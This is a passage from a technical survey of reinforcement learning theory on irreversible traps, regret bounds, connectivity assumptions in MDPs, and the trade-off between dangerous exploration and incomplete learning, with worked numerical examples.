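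So only a class of environments can be unlearnable, not a single environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the heaven-and-hell pair as an example of an unlearnable class. Adding more environments to the pair cannot make it learnable, since the learner would still have to do well in the original two. This is why, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, AIXI satisfies no regret bound for the class of all computable environments. A very broad hypothesis class is not a safe choice for a learner that knows little, because it is bound to include such pairs.

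As shown earlier, a countable class of environments is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. Every unlearnable countable class therefore contains a finite subset that is unlearnable.

A class of worlds can contain traps and still be learnable. If button C is fatal in every world in the class, for example, the learner can just never press it.

### Different versions of the argument

In Kosoy's version, only the bad action is irreversible. The learner starts in a state where action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves it in the same state. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. In the other environment, a and b are swapped. A learner that survives its first action knows which action is fatal but must keep avoiding it, whereas a learner in heaven can take any action. The bound is essentially unchanged, because the first action is fatal with probability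 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, and a wrong choice loses the reward from all but at most one step. The proof therefore requires hell to be permanent, but not heaven.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the version in which both outcomes are permanent. They present it as a diagram, without a formal proof, to explain why learning needs further assumptions. An untried action might lead to heaven, so the learner can't ignore it, but it might also lead to hell, so the learner can't risk it. They also measure regret differently, against a mentor who starts in the same state and need not be perfect. If the mentor reaches heaven and the learner reaches hell, the learner's regret is T − 1 over T steps. If the mentor would also have gone to hell, the learner has no regret, so this form of the argument requires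 a mentor who would have chosen well.

The same difficulty arises in more practical problems. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies a decision-maker who allots limited resources to incoming requests and whose decisions can affect the state in which later requests arrive. It constructs two cases that differ only in how likely each request is. Any policy that doesn't know these probabilities has regret of at least a fixed constant times T − 1 in at least one case, for every horizon T. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a simple example in which no policy can learn. Its main theorem would have nothing to apply to in such a world, so the paper considers only worlds whose states are sufficiently connected.

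### Is regret too harsh?

The learner in hell did nothing foolish, since it had no information when it chose. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* raises this objection and suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. By that measure, the two-button problem is easy, because no learner makes more than one error, even if a wrong first press loses it a lifetime's reward.

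*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) points out an awkward consequence of a related standard, which requires only that the learner eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. A learner that deliberately entered an inescapable hell would count as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Counting errors is a reasonable way to assign blame, but regret measures the learner's losses, which can be as large after an excusable mistake as after a careless one.

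### How alike must the two worlds be?

The proof uses two worlds that look exactly the same until it is too late, but the argument extends to worlds that look somewhat different. This matters because the proof doesn't show that real worlds come in identical-looking pairs, and a learner often has some warning. Suppose the learner sees some evidence before it presses anything, and let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of that evidence in the two worlds, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. The learner's probability of pressing A can then differ by at most d between the worlds. Its two regrets add up to at least 1 − d, so the larger is at least (1 − d)/2.

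A single clue that is right 90% of the time gives d = 0.8, so the worst-case regret is at least 0.1, which the learner achieves by following the clue. If the clue is right only 60% of the time, the worst-case regret is at least 0.4. But if the learner can safely gather 100 independent clues of this weaker kind, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time, and gathering them takes at most 100 steps. As the learner's lifetime grows, it can gather more clues and its regret goes to zero, even though both worlds contain a trap.

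Success depends on whether the learner can get evidence about an irreversible action without taking it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the problem hopeless for a learner that can learn only by trying actions, but note that learners in the real world can also ask for help.

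## How do the standard guarantees get round irreversible mistakes?

Many theorems in reinforcement learning show that a learner with no outside help can bring its average regret down to zero. They don't contradict the two-button argument, because each changes the problem. As Kosoy observes, theorists usually either let the learner start over or assume that the world has no traps. They can also change the measure, so that the learner is judged only on what it does from its present state onwards.

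### Starting over

Suppose a learner spends 100,000 steps in the two-button world, and the world returns to its starting state every 100 steps, giving 1,000 episodes. In the first episode the learner has to guess, and it has a one in two chance of losing all 100 units of reward. After that it knows the good button and presses it at the start of each of the other 999 episodes. Its expected regret is 50 units, or 0.05% of the possible reward. In a single run of 100,000 steps without resets, a wrong first guess loses all 100,000 units, so the expected regret is 50,000 units, or half the possible reward.

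Adding more episodes does not increase the expected regret of 50 units, so average regret goes to zero and the pair of environments becomes learnable. Longer episodes increase the expected regret from the first guess. With ten episodes of 10,000 steps, it is 5,000 units, or 5%.

Resets also affect how a good learner behaves. Kosoy remarks that algorithms with low episodic regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter. Such a learner has to try an action to find out whether it leads to hell or to heaven. Many algorithms do this as the bandit learner did, by choosing at random with some small probability ε. If one of ten buttons is fatal and ε is 1%, the learner has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of randomly pressing the fatal button at each step. The chance that it does so is 63% within 1,000 steps and above 99.99% within 10,000.

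Reducing ε as 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far, delays the fatal press, but the learner still presses the button eventually with probability 1. If ε falls fast enough to leave a nonzero chance of never pressing it, the learner has the same chance of never trying a good button that happened to look bad at first.

When a reset follows, entering a trap costs at most the rest of one episode, which is a reasonable price for the information. Kosoy argues that the price is unacceptable for a learner that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, if no simulation captures enough of the real world to train it safely beforehand. (Kosoy's own solution uses a mentor.)

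### Worlds with a way back

Theorists who study a single run usually assume that the learner can undo its mistakes. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A measure of how well connected it is comes from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the diameter D as the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the quickest policy:

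D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the learner eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. All the other states must be reachable from one another.

In both kinds of MDP, a learner in a bad state can travel to a good one, so the best long-run average reward, ρ*, is the same from every state. In the notation of the previous section, V⁰(s) = ρ* for every state s. It follows that Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s) for every action a, so every action avoids traps and a mistake can only waste time.

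Jaksch and colleagues designed an algorithm for communicating MDPs, UCRL2, on the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The learner records what each action in each state has paid and where it has led. From these records it works out which MDPs are still statistically plausible, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. It makes a new plan once it has used some action in some state as often during the current phase as in all earlier phases together. (Jaksch and colleagues call these phases episodes, but nothing resets between them.)

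The learner either gets the reward its optimistic guess predicted or sees lower rewards that eventually make that MDP implausible, and then it switches to another. This reasoning fails in the two-button example. Either button might lead to heaven, so an optimistic learner presses one, and if the choice was wrong, it finds out too late to recover.

For an MDP with S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

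34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Regret here means T·ρ* minus the reward collected. The factor D appears because an exploratory action may take the learner to a bad part of the world, and returning may take up to D steps. In a bandit, an exploratory action loses at most one unit of reward.

The bound grows as √T, so average regret goes to zero, but this can take much longer when the diameter is large. With three states, two actions and a diameter of 100, about 1.3 trillion steps are enough to guarantee an average regret below 0.1 with 95% probability. With a diameter of 1,000, the guarantee takes about 146 trillion steps. These are upper limits, and a learner may need far fewer steps.

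A modified two-button world shows the effect of the diameter more directly. Suppose that in hell a door back to the buttons opens with some small probability at each step, and that a learner in heaven may leave whenever it likes. The world is now communicating, and its diameter is about the expected wait for the door. A learner that guesses once and remembers the result has roughly the following expected regret over 100,000 steps:

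| Chance that the door opens at each step | Diameter | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 31,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 49,750 |
| none | infinite | 50,000 |

A quasi-trap is a harmful but reversible mistake, such as entering a low-reward state whose exit opens once in 10 million steps. For a learner that runs for 100,000 steps, it is nearly the same as a real trap.

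Quasi-traps can spoil a guarantee even if the learner never enters one, because the diameter is a maximum over all pairs of states. If a world has a ravine that takes a million steps to climb out of, its diameter is at least a million, even if the learner can easily see the ravine and has no reason to go near it.

No algorithm can remove the diameter from the worst case entirely. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and all large enough S, A, D and T, some MDP of that size and diameter forces an expected regret of at least

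0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

For ten states, ten actions and a diameter of one million, this lower bound is 1.5 million units over a run of 100 million steps, or 1.5% of the most the learner could earn. Quadrupling the diameter doubles the lower bound and quadruples the upper bound.

### The cost of a bad position

The diameter counts the steps needed to get from one state to another, but a slow journey loses little reward if the states along the way are rewarding themselves. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) replaced the diameter with the bias span, H, which also takes account of reward. The bias of a state is the total reward, above or below the long-run average, that the best policy can expect from starting there. H is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, which is the extra reward the best policy can expect from starting in the best state rather than the worst.

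If rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is never more than D, because a learner in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average, losing at most one unit of reward per step. H can be much smaller than D, as in a two-state example from Bartlett and Tewari. With one choice of numbers, the first state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and has an action that leads to the second with probability 1/1,000. The second state gives a reward of 1 per step forever and has no way back. Reaching it takes 1,000 steps on average, and the learner loses 0.1 units of reward on each of them, so H is 100. The diameter is infinite because the learner can never return to the first state, even though it would have no reason to.

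Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, is a more cautious form of UCRL2. It looks for a plausible MDP with a high average reward, after subtracting a penalty for a large bias span. The penalty makes it less likely to choose an MDP whose high rewards are in states that are very hard to reach. Its regret is of order H·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, in weakly communicating MDPs. Bartlett and Tewari don't extend the result to general MDPs because the learner may start in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards.

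A practical version of REGAL needs an upper limit on the bias span, H, in advance. Bartlett and Tewari proposed another version that doesn't need one, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof. The learner can't simply measure H either. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, show that for any number of samples, there are two four-state worlds that those samples cannot reliably tell apart, even though one has a bias span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large one. A finite amount of experience cannot rule out a sufficiently rare event, as with Moore's sealed machines.

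A learner can nevertheless do well without knowing H, if it lives long enough. The best possible order of regret in weakly communicating MDPs is √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors, and by 2024 an efficient algorithm had achieved it with no advance knowledge of H. But according to Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, its guarantee reaches that order only after about H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. For H = S = A = 10, this is 10⁷⁰. Their own algorithm needs about H²S³A steps, or a million in the same example, and about 100,000 if the learner is told H. (All these figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

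They also prove that some of this difference is unavoidable. Without knowing H, no algorithm can keep the early part of its regret, which does not depend on T, from growing roughly as H², whereas an algorithm that knows H can keep that growth proportional to H. So even when every mistake is reversible, a learner does worse if it doesn't know how much reward a mistake can lose.

### States with no way in

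Connection can also fail harmlessly, when a description of the world includes states that never occur. Fruit and colleagues cite a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up and drops off passengers. Listing every combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination gives 500 states, but the taxi cannot reach 100 of them from any permitted start.

These phantom states mislead optimistic learners such as UCRL2, which assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that some action may still lead there. UCRL2 therefore keeps searching, and its regret in the taxi problem grew in proportion to time. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, stops searching sooner. In a problem with S states and A actions, if TUCRL has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching a new state, it assumes that taking that action there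 never leads to one. With ten states and ten actions, the limit is 100 tries after a million steps. Because the limit rises with t, TUCRL eventually reconsiders each possibility it has ruled out. Its regret after T steps is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the connected part.

Reconsidering loses some reward, and Fruit and colleagues prove that the learner can't avoid this loss. In their example, the starting state has two actions. One earns 1/2 per step. The other earns nothing but has an unknown probability ε of leading to a second state, where the learner can earn 1 per step. If ε is positive, however small, the second action is better in the long run because it needs to succeed only once. If ε is zero, every attempt loses half a unit of reward.

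Suppose the learner must find the second state within about 1/ε² steps whenever a route exists. In a run of T steps, it has to allow for an ε as small as 1/√T, so it must try the second action about √T times. Over a million steps, that is about 1,000 tries, which waste 500 units if ε is zero. A learner could give up sooner and keep its regret to the order of log T when no route exists. But if a route did exist, its regret might then grow linearly for a number of steps exponential in some power of the diameter.

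TUCRL does not solve the problem of traps. The TUCRL paper's abstract claims efficient learning in any finite MDP, but the proof assumes that the learner starts in a connected region. In a multichain MDP, the learner must therefore be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. It can never enter the states outside that region, so it cannot fall into a trap there.

Later work slightly relaxed the condition on the starting state. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) gave the first guarantees of finite sample complexity for a single run in any weakly communicating MDP, including runs that begin in a state the learner will leave for good. The learner first acts at random until it has almost certainly reached the connected part. From then on, it returns to every state repeatedly, and each time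 it repeats an action there it gets an independent sample of what follows. The number of steps needed to find a policy within ε of the best average reward grows roughly as 1/ε². The method works because random actions in a weakly communicating MDP can end in only one region.

### A separate limit for each world

The order √T describes the hardest world for a given length of run. In any one communicating world, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, prove that every consistent learner, meaning one whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every world of the class, has a regret of at least about

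K(M) · log T

in world M. Between a million and a trillion steps, log T only doubles, while √T grows a thousandfold.

The constant K(M) measures the least reward a learner can give up while still exploring enough. A learner that always follows the best policies for M sees only part of the world. Some other MDP may look exactly the same in that part but have a better policy elsewhere, so a consistent learner has to collect enough evidence to rule out every such MDP. Its visits must also form a possible path through the states, with as many departures from each state as arrivals. If the evidence it needs is in a remote state, K(M) therefore includes the reward lost in travelling there and back.

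In *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, Boone (2025) then constructed an algorithm whose regret matches this limit, so K(M) is the right measure of how hard a communicating world is to learn in the very long run. But Boone and Maillard show that computing K(M) is, on standard assumptions, harder than solving NP-complete problems, and Boone shows that a tiny change in the world can make K(M) jump.

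The calculation also shows why theorists assume that the states are connected. A learner that takes an action leading into a trap can never return to repeat it, so that action can't be part of a path that enters and leaves each state equally often. If a rival world differs from the true one only in what that action does, no such path can provide evidence against the rival.

### Judging the learner from where it stands

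A theorist who doesn't want to assume anything about connection can use a gentler measure. One is asymptotic optimality, the standard from the previous section that asks the learner only to act eventually as well as possible from wherever it is. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest expected future reward after the history hₜ that the learner has actually produced, and V(π, hₜ) the expected future reward of its own policy π. The standard requires that

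V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

The comparison starts afresh at every step. In hell, V* and V are both zero, so a trapped learner scores perfectly. (What tends to happen to asymptotically optimal learners in dangerous worlds is the subject of the next section.)

Another such measure, γ-regret, adds up the shortfalls along the learner's own path. Zamir and colleagues define it for an MDP as

Regret_γ(T) = Σₜ [(1 − γ) · V*_γ(sₜ) − rₜ],

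where sₜ is the learner's state at step t, rₜ is its reward, and V*_γ(sₜ) is the highest discounted total that any policy could expect from that state. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this total into a reward per step.

If the learner presses the wrong button, the first term is 1 because the best policy could have earned 1 per step and the learner received nothing. Every later term is zero. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's γ-regret is 1 and its ordinary regret is 100,000.

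A learner can even get a lower γ-regret by entering a trap than by acting optimally. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while another gives a reward of 1 once and then leaves the learner in hell. With γ = 0.99, the first action is better, and a learner that always takes it has a γ-regret of zero. A learner that takes the second action receives 1 when the standard was 0.5, so its first term is −0.5. Every later term is zero, so its total is −0.5, which is lower than that of the learner that avoided the trap.

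Jaksch and colleagues object to a similar measure because, if γ is 0, a learner that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret along its own path, even though it may never go where the best rewards are. They prefer to compare the learner's rewards with those the best policy would collect on its own path.

Kosoy describes a version that divides a single run into blocks and, in each block, compares the learner with a policy that has the same past but behaves optimally in that block. Some authors call this episodic learning too, although no reset takes place. If the 100,000-step run in the two-button world is divided into 1,000 blocks, the learner's expected regret is 50 units, the same as with real resets, but its expected loss of reward is still 50,000 units.

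What recommends γ-regret is that a learner can keep its average low in every finite MDP, with no assumption about connection. In a weakly communicating MDP, it also controls ordinary regret. Zamir and colleagues show that

Regret(T) ≤ (1 − γ) · span(V*_γ) · T + Regret_γ(T),

where the span is the difference in V*_γ between the best and worst states. It is at most 2H, so choosing γ = 1 − 1/T reduces the first term to at most 2H, which doesn't grow with T. In the two-button world, however, heaven and hell differ by 1/(1 − γ). The first term would then equal T, the whole reward of the run. The gentler measure is thus a good substitute for the stricter one where there are no traps, but it says almost nothing about regret where there are.

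### Practising in a simulator

General MDPs, including those with traps, are learnable if the learner can practise without consequences. A simulator, in the sense theorists use here, lets the learner choose any state and action and see a sample of what would happen next. This is more powerful than a reset, which only returns the learner to the start. With a simulator, the learner can solve the two-button problem by simulating one press of each button.

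Zurek and Chen determined how many samples such a learner needs. In a weakly communicating MDP with S states and A actions, the number grows as SAH/ε², where H is the bias span and ε is the permitted shortfall in long-run average reward. In general MDPs, the bias span is not enough to determine the number, because it measures each state against that state's own best long-run average and so leaves out differences between good and bad regions.

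They illustrate this with a world of three states. In the first, a tempting action gives a reward of 1 per step but eventually drops the learner, after say 10,000 steps on average, into a state that gives no reward forever. Another action leads at once to a state that gives 0.5 per step forever. The bias span is zero, yet the learner needs about 10,000 samples of the tempting action to see one fall, and until then that action looks better. Even a fully informed learner would prefer the tempting action if its effective horizon were below about 10,000 steps.

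Zurek and Chen therefore add a second quantity, the transient time B. It is an upper limit, over all fixed policies and starting states, on the expected time before the learner settles among states that it will keep revisiting. In the example, B is 10,000. The number of samples needed in a general MDP is of order

SA(B + H)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. For the three-state world with ε = 0.1, this comes to about six million samples, ignoring constants.

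The formula counts samples, not lost reward, because a simulated fall harms nobody. It also assumes that the simulator uses the true probabilities. If its builders don't know about the fall and have no data that includes one, a learner trained in it will choose the tempting action. Zurek and Chen call low regret in general MDPs trivially impossible when the learner has only a single run and no simulator.

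Research in 2026 extended the range of methods for multichain MDPs, but the guarantees still depend on strong conditions. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) study learners that improve a policy by small adjustments, including learners with a simulator. They compare the result only with policies that give every action a positive probability. In Kosoy's version of the two-button world, action a is safe and action b is fatal whenever the learner takes it. Any policy that gives b a positive probability eventually takes it, so its long-run average reward is zero. The best policy, which never takes b, earns 1 but is excluded from the comparison, so a learner that takes b immediately counts as optimal by this standard.

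*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) instead presents methods that use the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but not how likely each outcome is. The graph can show, for example, that a robot may be unable to climb back up a steep slope. Knowing the graph would not solve the two-button problem, because both environments can have the same graph, in which button A leads to one room, button B leads to another, and neither room has an exit. The environments differ only in which room gives reward.

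## Does a learner have to choose between danger and ignorance?

Even a trapped learner automatically meets asymptotic optimality, but a learner that is sure to meet it in every world has to keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. Leaving some actions untried is safer, but the learner may then be permanently wrong about them.

### A theorem about curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if a learner is strongly asymptotically optimal, and the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

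A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between V*(hₜ) and V(π, hₜ) goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Future rewards are discounted, and V is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. This class is far wider than the class of finite-state MDPs, because a computable environment can change its rules over time or never return to the same state.

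An event is any property of the learner's complete, endless history, such as "the lamp comes on at some point" or "something destroys the learner". An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. For example, destruction stays accessible to a learner that walks past a cliff every day, because jumping on any of those days would probably kill it. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

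Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption about the environment requires that the learner's value V never settle near 1 or keep returning arbitrarily close to it. The learner may still receive the maximum reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, a patient learner's V stays near 0.5.

### Why the learner tries everything

The proof depends on the lemma that, under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

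Suppose, to the contrary, that the learner might press a red button seven times and then never again, although it keeps passing the button. A rival environment could be identical to the true one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1. The rival is computable because it needs only the true environment's program and a counter. A learner that stops after seven presses sees the same history in both environments.

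In the rival, the best policy would press the button, so V* is 1 every time the learner passes it. By the No Heaven assumption, the learner's value keeps falling short of 1 by some margin. The gap between the two values therefore does not go to zero, so the learner is not asymptotically optimal in the rival, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument works for any number of presses, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by induction.

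The theorem follows from the lemma. If destruction stays accessible, the lemma implies that there is no limit to the number of times the learner attempts the fatal plan. Each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the learner, so its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The bound approaches zero as N grows, so the chance of surviving every attempt is zero.

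### Destroyed or incapacitated

A strongly asymptotically optimal learner therefore either gets destroyed or loses every lasting means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated. They admit the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had such means, but they argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of ability in losing them all. They mention mental hospitals, where staff know a patient can use even a pen for self-destruction.

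The theorem holds for every event, so it applies under any definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the learner's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards.

However, "incapacitated" can be too strong a word. Under the formal definition, an event also becomes inaccessible if the learner can still cause it, but with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Suppose a learner keeps making backup copies of itself, so that a dangerous act at step t has only a 1/t² chance of destroying it. Even if it did something dangerous at every step from step 100 onwards, its total risk of being destroyed would be about 1%. It would count as incapacitated even though all its other abilities were intact.

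The theorem also sets no time limit. If a learner explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploratory action has a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of dying is only about 13% within the first million steps and 25% within the first trillion.

### How the known agents explore

Weak asymptotic optimality requires the gap between V* and V to go to zero only on average over time. Suppose one lever pays two times in three and another pays one time in three. A strongly optimal learner's probability of choosing the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal learner may keep going back to the worse lever, as long as the share of steps it spends there approaches zero.

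Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weak optimality, but it covers only dangerous situations that recur regularly, meaning that they take up a positive share of all steps in the long run. With probability 1, every event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A weakly optimal learner, unlike a strongly optimal one, could therefore ignore a cliff that it passes only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

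Thompson sampling and BayesExp, two of the best-known agents with such guarantees, are weakly optimal. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to it. If some policy would do better in a false environment, the agent eventually picks that environment and tries the policy. BayesExp estimates how much a period of exploration would change its beliefs, and explores whenever this expected information gain is above a threshold that falls over time.

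*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented Inq, the first agent shown to be strongly optimal in every computable environment. The proof assumes that Inq does not become ever more farsighted, as is the case under ordinary discounting by γ. At each step, Inq may follow an "expedition", a plan chosen to be as informative as possible for its length. The more information Inq expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it, up to a maximum probability that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero.

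A strongly optimal agent has to act partly at random, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all these environments. Randomness lets a learner explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit. But this rule fails in some worlds. If something worth learning is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the learner will explore at just one of those steps on average, even if it runs forever.

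All three agents try everything infinitely often, even where the No Heaven assumption is false. Cohen and colleagues also tested them in a small simulated grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave −30 per step forever. Over 20 runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps, while a fourth agent, which left its exploration to a mentor, avoided them. Learners designed for low regret in worlds without traps also fall into traps where they exist, but the theorem is more troubling because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

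### A good option that stays untried

A learner can avoid the dangers of exploration by not exploring, but this can leave it ignorant even where exploring would be harmless. Suppose a known option pays 0.5 at every step. An untried one pays 0.7 at every step with probability 0.2, and otherwise pays 0.4. Its expected pay is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

A short-sighted learner, which considers only the next reward, takes the known option. Its initial credence of 0.2 that the untried option is better was reasonable, but the learner never gains evidence that would change it, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If the untried option does pay 0.7, the learner loses 0.2 units per step, or 200,000 units in a million steps.

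A more patient learner would try the option once. It expects to lose 0.04 units on the trial, but afterwards it can keep whichever option is better, for an expected 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54 per step. With discounting, the trial is worthwhile if

(1 − γ) × 0.46 + γ × 0.54 > 0.5,

which holds whenever γ is above 0.5. This is an effective horizon of only two steps.

Patience is less reliable when one trial doesn't show how good an option is. Suppose each option gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the figures above are the probabilities of receiving 1. Even a good option may fail several times in a row, and the learner may then reasonably give up on it permanently, like the bird that abandoned the better lever.

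Economists trace this problem to Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). His seller doesn't know how demand depends on price, so each price is like a lever with an unknown payout. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that when the set of prices is finite, a seller who follows the best possible policy is generally not certain to ever learn the true demand. This is called incomplete learning, and it can happen to a learner that reasons correctly and takes full account of the value of information.

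### How patience changes the chance of error

In the example with random payouts, let q be the learner's current credence that the untried option is the good one. Another trial loses 0.1 − 0.3q in expected reward at once. Even if that trial revealed the whole truth, it would bring an average gain of only 0.2q at each later step. The learner should therefore stop trying the option if

0.1 − 0.3q > 0.2q · γ/(1 − γ).

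For γ = 0.9, this is true whenever q is below about 4.8%. Each failure halves the odds that the option is good, so three failures at the start reduce them from 1:4 to 1:32, or a credence of about 3%. A good option has a 2.7% chance of failing three times in a row. The same calculation for more patient learners gives these figures:

| γ | Effective horizon | Initial failures after which the learner has certainly given up | Chance of this if the option is good |
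|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 6 | 0.07% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 9 | 0.002% |

The last column gives only the minimum chance of error, because the learner may give up sooner and other unlucky sequences can have the same effect. The chance of error is never zero while γ is below 1, but it goes to zero as γ approaches 1, because a more patient learner continues until its credence is much lower, and a true hypothesis seldom looks that improbable. The chance that the evidence ever cuts the odds of a true hypothesis by a factor of k is at most 1/k. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) likewise traced incomplete learning in a general class of bandits to the discounting of future rewards.

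In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, Kelly considered levers that pay 1 or 0 and look alike at the start. As the learner becomes more patient, the optimal policy tends towards always pulling the lever with the fewest failures so far. Such a learner would switch from a lever that had paid seven times in ten to one that had failed on its only trial, because the first has three failures and the second has one.

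### When safe actions give no evidence

Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who can charge any price within a range and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, a customer offered the price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 50%, so the customer's decision gives no evidence about which curve is correct. For a seller who is two-thirds confident in the second curve, a price of 1 also gives the highest expected revenue from the next customer, so a short-sighted seller with that belief will charge 1 forever. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so this seller permanently loses about 8% of the possible revenue if the first curve is correct and about 6% if the second is.

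A seller can also drift towards such a belief, as Loertscher and McLennan (2020) explain in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*. As the belief gets closer to the critical one, the seller's price becomes less informative, so the belief changes less. Suppose each customer's decision multiplies the distance from the critical belief by either 1/2 or 3/2, with equal probability. The average distance then stays the same, but one change of each kind reduces the distance to 3/4 of its starting value, and ten of each reduce it to about 6%. Loertscher and McLennan prove that learners who care somewhat about the future can get stuck in the same way. But if γ is close to 1, choosing a nearly uninformative action is generally not optimal.

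Harrison and colleagues modified the short-sighted policy in two ways that fix the problem. With either modification, the seller's total expected loss relative to a seller who knows the correct curve stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. If a policy keeps prices at least a minimum distance from the uninformative price, the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast.

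A learner does not need to experiment deliberately if everything it does is informative. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied levers whose average payouts all depend on a single unknown number, so pulling any lever gives evidence about all of them. Under their conditions, every policy eventually reveals that number, and even a short-sighted learner settles on the best lever with probability 1. But if one lever's payout doesn't depend on the unknown number, and that lever would be the best choice under some beliefs, even the optimal policy may stop learning and settle on it permanently when another lever is better.

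### Avoidance that confirms itself

The untried options so far would have paid the same whenever the learner tried them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, found that avoiding an option can also make the learner worse at it. (Theirs are not traps in the sense used here, since the learner could recover by changing its behaviour and relearning.)

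In their simplest task, the learner chooses one of two branches, S or E. It then sees the values of two of three features and must reproduce them from a two-dimensional internal representation. At least two features have to overlap, and the learner confuses overlapping features when they appear together. Features 1 and 2 never appear together on branch S, and features 2 and 3 never appear together on branch E.

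A learner that always chooses S does best by giving features 1 and 2 the same direction, which does no harm on S but causes errors on E. In one example, the reward before subtracting any loss for errors is 0 on S and 0.5 on E. With its current representation, the learner gets 0 on S and would get −0.5 on E, so it is right to predict that switching now would lower its reward. But if it adapted its representation to E, it would get 0.5 there.

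Shi and colleagues prove that both habits are stable. In this example, a learner that initially chooses E less than about 44% of the time ends up always choosing S, even if its representation is always the best one for its current experience. Occasional visits to E may not help, because as long as E makes up less than about 38% of the learner's experience, the best representation is the same as if it never went there. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, a learner that keeps trying both levers, however rarely, eventually finds the better one.

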